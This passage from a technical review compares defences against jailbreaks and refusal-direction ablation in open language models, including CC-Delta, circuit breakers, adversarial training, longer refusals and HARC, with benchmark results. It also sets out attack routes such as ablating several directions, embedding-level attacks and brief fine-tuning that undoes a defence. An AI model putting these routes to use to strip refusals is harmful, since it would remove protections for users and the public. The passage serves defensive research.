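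| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 41.3 |

Features learned from fixed templates also appear to help against rewritten requests, which is good evidence that CC-Delta picks up more than the templates' wording. However, protection was substantial only with the looser limit. With no limit, safety on the twelve fixed attacks reached about 99% on every model, but fluency fell to between 0% and 20%. StrongREJECT scores garbled replies near zero, so much of that safety may come from unusable replies.

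CC-Delta does less damage to general knowledge than the earlier method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, the MMLU score fell by less than a point at the 10-point limit and by 3.8 points at full strength, compared with almost 9 points with O'Brien and colleagues' method. The main damage was instead to instruction-following, which fell by 7 to 9 points at the 10-point limit. Over-refusal rose more slowly than instruction-following fell. Assogba and colleagues credit the choice of features. The trade-off became much worse when they ranked features only by the size of their change, without the statistical test, or when they included the words of the template. Adding a typical amount instead of imposing a fixed value may also help, but no experiment isolates that difference.

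The selected features resemble those that PAIR suppressed in Swain and Dutta's study. All 25 top-ranked features on Llama were less active in the jailbreaks, and 19 of them never fired there. Their automatic labels don't help explain why. One concerns restrictions on free speech, but others refer to musicians, health drinks and the Java programming language.

Neither team tested its defence against ablation of one or several directions. CC-Delta restores many features at once, so it might counter a prompt that lowers several signals. An attacker who ablates the refusal direction in layers after the edit would remove the part of v along that direction.

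### Rerouting harmful activations

Retraining can build a defence into the weights. The best-known method is representation rerouting, or "circuit breakers", which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It tries to make the model unable to continue a harmful answer once something has defeated refusal, rather than strengthening the refusal signal.

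Training uses a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy that changes through small added weight matrices. One set of texts contains harmful replies, often with the request removed so that the model doesn't refuse before the harmful part begins. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound bad and, for Llama, normal refusals. If x_old and x_new are the activations of the two copies on the same text, the losses are

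rerouting loss = max(0, cos(x_old, x_new)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖x_old − x_new‖ on other text

The first loss, which handles rerouting, reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) gives a loss of zero. The second loss penalizes changes to other activations. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are equal.

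Average attack success over ten conditions, one of them without an attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. One attack targeted the model's internal representations, and its success on Llama fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

Circuit breakers are less robust to white-box attacks than first reported. Zou and colleagues tested an attack that adjusts the numbers representing the input tokens instead of choosing real words, and reported 9.6% success on Llama. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached 100%. The attack requires access to the model's weights, which chat users don't have, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. It does show that the model could still produce the harmful content.

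Later teams retrained the method on other models, with mixed results. On Llama 3.1 8B, Assogba and colleagues measured a rise in safety from 67.5% to 74.3% with no loss of usefulness. On Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, safety rose to between 83% and 87%, but fluency fell from almost 100% to below 4%. They count this as a severe loss of usefulness, which is partly unfair because they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, which rerouting is meant to disrupt. Instruction-following is a better measure of the effect on ordinary users. It fell by 19 points on Gemma 2 2B and 46 on Gemma 2 9B, but only 3 on Qwen.

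Of these defences, only rerouting has a result from removing several directions together. Piras and colleagues reached 26% this way on the rerouted Mistral 7B. Testing with only their standard single direction would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it and reward it for resisting. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu et al., 2024) uses ablation as the attack. The method removes the difference-in-means direction while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains on ordinary requests so that the model stays helpful, and recomputes the direction as the weights change. Yu and colleagues reported that the method made three open models more resistant to a range of attacks and used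 much less computing than methods that search for a new attack at every step.

Because the method removes one direction at a time, a model can satisfy the training objective by refusing through another direction. Suppose the model refuses when its total evidence for refusal exceeds 10, and a harmful request contributes 14 along direction r and nothing elsewhere. Removing r leaves 0, so the model answers. Training can fix this by teaching the model to add 12 along a second direction, s.

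| Removed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14, refuses | 26, refuses |
| r | 0, answers | 12, refuses |
| s | 14, refuses | 14, refuses |
| r and s | 0, answers | 0, answers |

The trained model still refuses when either direction is removed, but not when both are. The defence creates this redundancy, which could make combining directions matter more than it did in the original model.

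Recomputing the direction partly addresses this. After training, the new difference in means points along (14, 12), and removing it from that request removes both signals, so the model would have to learn to use a third. But if some requests relied mainly on r and others on s, as in the clusters that Piras and colleagues designed their method for, the training would never remove the whole signal from either group.

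At each step, latent adversarial training searches for the small change to the activations that most favours a harmful reply, then trains the model to give a safe one despite it. Because these changes can point in any direction, the training should cover more directions than a method that fixes one in advance, but only for changes below a set size, which full ablation can exceed.

In the tests by Assogba and colleagues, latent adversarial training raised safety to 91.3% on Gemma 2 2B, 99.3% on Gemma 2 9B and 99.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered instruction-following by 21, 55 and 67 points. The trade-off was far better on Qwen2.5 7B, where safety was 79.5% and instruction-following fell by only 4 points. CC-Delta did worse on both measures there, with 70.4% safety at the 10-point limit. The team writes that CC-Delta matches this training's safety on Llama with much better usefulness, but in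 their table the only CC-Delta setting with similar safety (99.3%) has a lower average usefulness score, 31.2 against 35.9.

### Longer refusals

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes models on longer refusals that discuss the request and give reasons before declining. This is meant to spread the refusal signal over many tokens of the reply. With a stock refusal, the signal is strong just before the first word, where the standard method measures it.

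The paper tested Llama 2 7B and two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Removing the standard refusal direction lowered refusal rates by at most 10% in the models trained to give extended refusals, compared with 70% to 80% in the original models. This fits the finding that removing the direction is less effective when the refusals used in training begin in more varied ways.

The protection may come partly from the standard attack's use of the activation just before the reply's first word. If the model begins its reply to a harmful request with a neutral discussion, that activation may contain little information about the later refusal. An attacker could instead compute directions from tokens where the reply turns from discussion to refusal, and remove several of them. A model that resists the standard attack may still be vulnerable to this one.

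### Tying recognition of harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues found that a model often still represents harm during a successful jailbreak. They used this finding to design a training method, HARC, which is meant to make the harm and refusal signals appear together, so that any remaining harm signal leads to a refusal.

HARC begins with the team's two pairs of harmfulness and refusal directions, one for prompts and one for replies. It then picks up to four layers in which harm and refusal are well separated but each prompt direction still resembles its counterpart in the replies. At these layers, let h be the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction, and r the cosine with the refusal direction. The training loss is

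harmful prompts: max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

harmless prompts: max(0, h) + max(0, r)

A harmful prompt with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises r, its refusal reading. The same rule applies to the replies. One additional loss term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and another penalises any change in its output on harmless prompts. Every 200 steps, the method recomputes the directions and blends them with the old ones.

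This loss rewards a high reading on each signal separately and does not make one depend on the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. After training, the two directions still became more similar in the trained layers and later ones.

The table shows average scores over four prompt attacks and the share of harmless prompts refused in two over-refusal tests. The paper calls the first measure an attack success rate, but it is a judge's average rating on a five-point scale, rescaled to 0 to 1.

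| Model | Attack score, before → after | XSTest refusals, before → after | CoCoNot refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

Attack scores fell sharply on all four models, and average performance on five capability tests changed by less than 1.5 points. Over-refusal fell or barely changed on the smaller models, but rose on both tests for the larger ones. The paper describes over-refusal as close to its original level, which is hard to reconcile with the increase from 2.7% to 14.8%.

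Requests hidden in code remained the weak point. Their score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 on Llama 8B and from 0.42 to 0.34 on Qwen 7B. These prompts barely activate either direction, so HARC has little to strengthen.

Chua and colleagues also trained versions without some of the terms. The terms for the two directions clearly help, lowering the average score over three attacks on Llama 8B from 0.23 to 0.12. The case for training on replies as well as prompts is weaker. Training on prompts alone gave the same 0.12 on Llama and a better score on Qwen 7B (0.15 compared with 0.17). Adding the replies mainly reduced over-refusal, by about one XSTest prompt on Llama and seven or eight on Qwen.

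HARC is designed for prompt attacks, and the paper reports no test that ablates directions in the trained model, singly or together. Making the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together might even help an attacker who ablates directions, because greater similarity between the two directions could make both signals easier to remove. If an activation lies along the harmfulness direction, ablating the refusal direction removes a share of the harmfulness signal equal to the square of the cosine between the two directions. That share is 1% with a cosine of 0.1 and 64% with a cosine of 0.8.

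HARC is also easy to undo by further training. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama 8B to its original behaviour, while a model with circuit breakers partly resisted up to about 400. The team attributes this to how little of the model HARC changes, which they also say is why it reduces ordinary performance so little.

### Does spreading refusal make it harder to remove?

Extended refusals and adversarial training may both spread refusal over more components. Whether this protects the model depends on how far its total evidence for refusing exceeds the threshold for refusal. The table again assumes a model that refuses when the total exceeds 10.

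| Arrangement | Total evidence | Signals the attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|
| One signal of 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Four signals of 6 | 24 | 3 |
| Twelve signals of 2 | 24 | 7 |
| Twelve signals of 1 | 12 | 2 |

In the second and third rows, each signal the defender adds increases the number the attacker must find. In the last row, the model has twelve signals but can lose only one and still refuse. Removing any two is enough to bypass refusal, and there are 66 such pairs, so spreading refusal across more signals has mostly given the attacker more targets. Backup features like those Prakash and colleagues looked for would add spare evidence that appears only after an attack.

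These counts assume that the attacker has to find the signals separately. If all twelve rise in the same proportions on every harmful request, the difference in means points along their sum, and ablating that one direction removes them all. A defender gains more when different requests rely on different signals, or when the signals appear at different layers and tokens, because the attacker then needs a method that finds several directions.

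Even then, the attacker may need little extra effort, since an automated search like that of Piras and colleagues can find the directions. Damage to the answers could be the more lasting protection. If removing seven directions also removes much of what the model needs to write a competent reply, the attacker gets compliance but little help. None of these defences comes with a measurement of that loss. Measuring it would require removing growing sets of directions from both the original and the defended model, with equally long searches for each, and scoring the answers for accuracy as well as refusal.
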